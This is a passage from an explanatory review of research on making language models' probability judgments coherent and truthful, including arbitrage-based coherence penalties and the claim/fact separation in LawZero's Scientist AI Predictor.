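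Training may not favor true statements over consistent false ones. In *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, Krestnikov (2026) argues from experiments with small language models that gradient descent favors short, internally consistent descriptions of the training data. On this account, models favor true statements only when the false alternatives are harder to compress. Scattered errors are hard to compress, but a systematic falsehood may be as easy to learn as the truth.

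### Penalties that need no right answers

Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a training penalty as well as a measurement. Since calculating the profit requires only the model's answers, a developer could train on sets of related questions whose correct answers nobody knows yet, such as questions about tomorrow's weather in Boston and New York.

The penalty is computed from all the answers together, so it can detect conflicts that separate checks miss. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and a model gives each a 0.4 chance of winning and a 0.6 chance of losing. Each pair of answers passes a negation check, but the three chances of winning add up to 1.2. A bettor who sells a third of a ticket on each candidate collects 0.40 and pays out 0.33, for a sure profit of about 0.07. By de Finetti's theorem, the largest profit a bettor can guarantee is zero exactly when the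 answers are coherent, so answers with a penalty of zero pass every coherence test.

Andrews suggests having a second model search for questions that expose conflicts, and including several wordings of each question so that the penalty also covers disagreements between wordings. The paper reports no training experiments. Dragonevskiy's experiments are the closest test, although the bettor in them could combine only two answers at a time. The runs that collapsed in those experiments support Andrews's warning that coherence can't be the only objective, because every coherent set of answers has a penalty of zero. That includes assigning 0.25 to each of the four explanations of the bridge collapse, and being certain of a wrong one.

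Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor in LawZero's Scientist AI to approximate the Bayesian posterior, a particular coherent set of credences obtained by updating a chosen prior distribution on all the training data. Most ordinary text enters the data as someone's claim, and only direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements enter as facts. When two authors contradict each other, ordinary pretraining rewards a model for giving different answers in their different styles. Separating claims from facts addresses this problem. The Predictor could assign probability 1 to one author having asserted a claim and the other having denied it, and still have a single credence in the claim.

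The Predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations. For example, it might give a sketch of a conjecture's proof a 0.8 chance of being sound. If the sketch is sound, the conjecture is certainly true, and if not, the Predictor might give the conjecture a 0.5 chance of being true. The average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. If the direct answer is 0.6, at least one of these probabilities must be wrong. Potash explains that the training objective penalizes inconsistencies among the probabilities of such explanations and that only the posterior minimizes it, so the two methods should agree in a well-trained Predictor. In Potash's tests, the best ordinary models came close to this agreement without such training, at least on short problems with all the evidence in the prompt.

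Bengio and colleagues support the design with a mathematical argument rather than measurements of a trained system. They specify what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but they don't give an algorithm for it. According to a summary of Bengio's interview with Robert Wiblin, the design can reuse much existing technology, but training a full-scale version from scratch would be expensive. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior can be mistaken if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad, so even a Predictor that matched it exactly could be wrong about the world.
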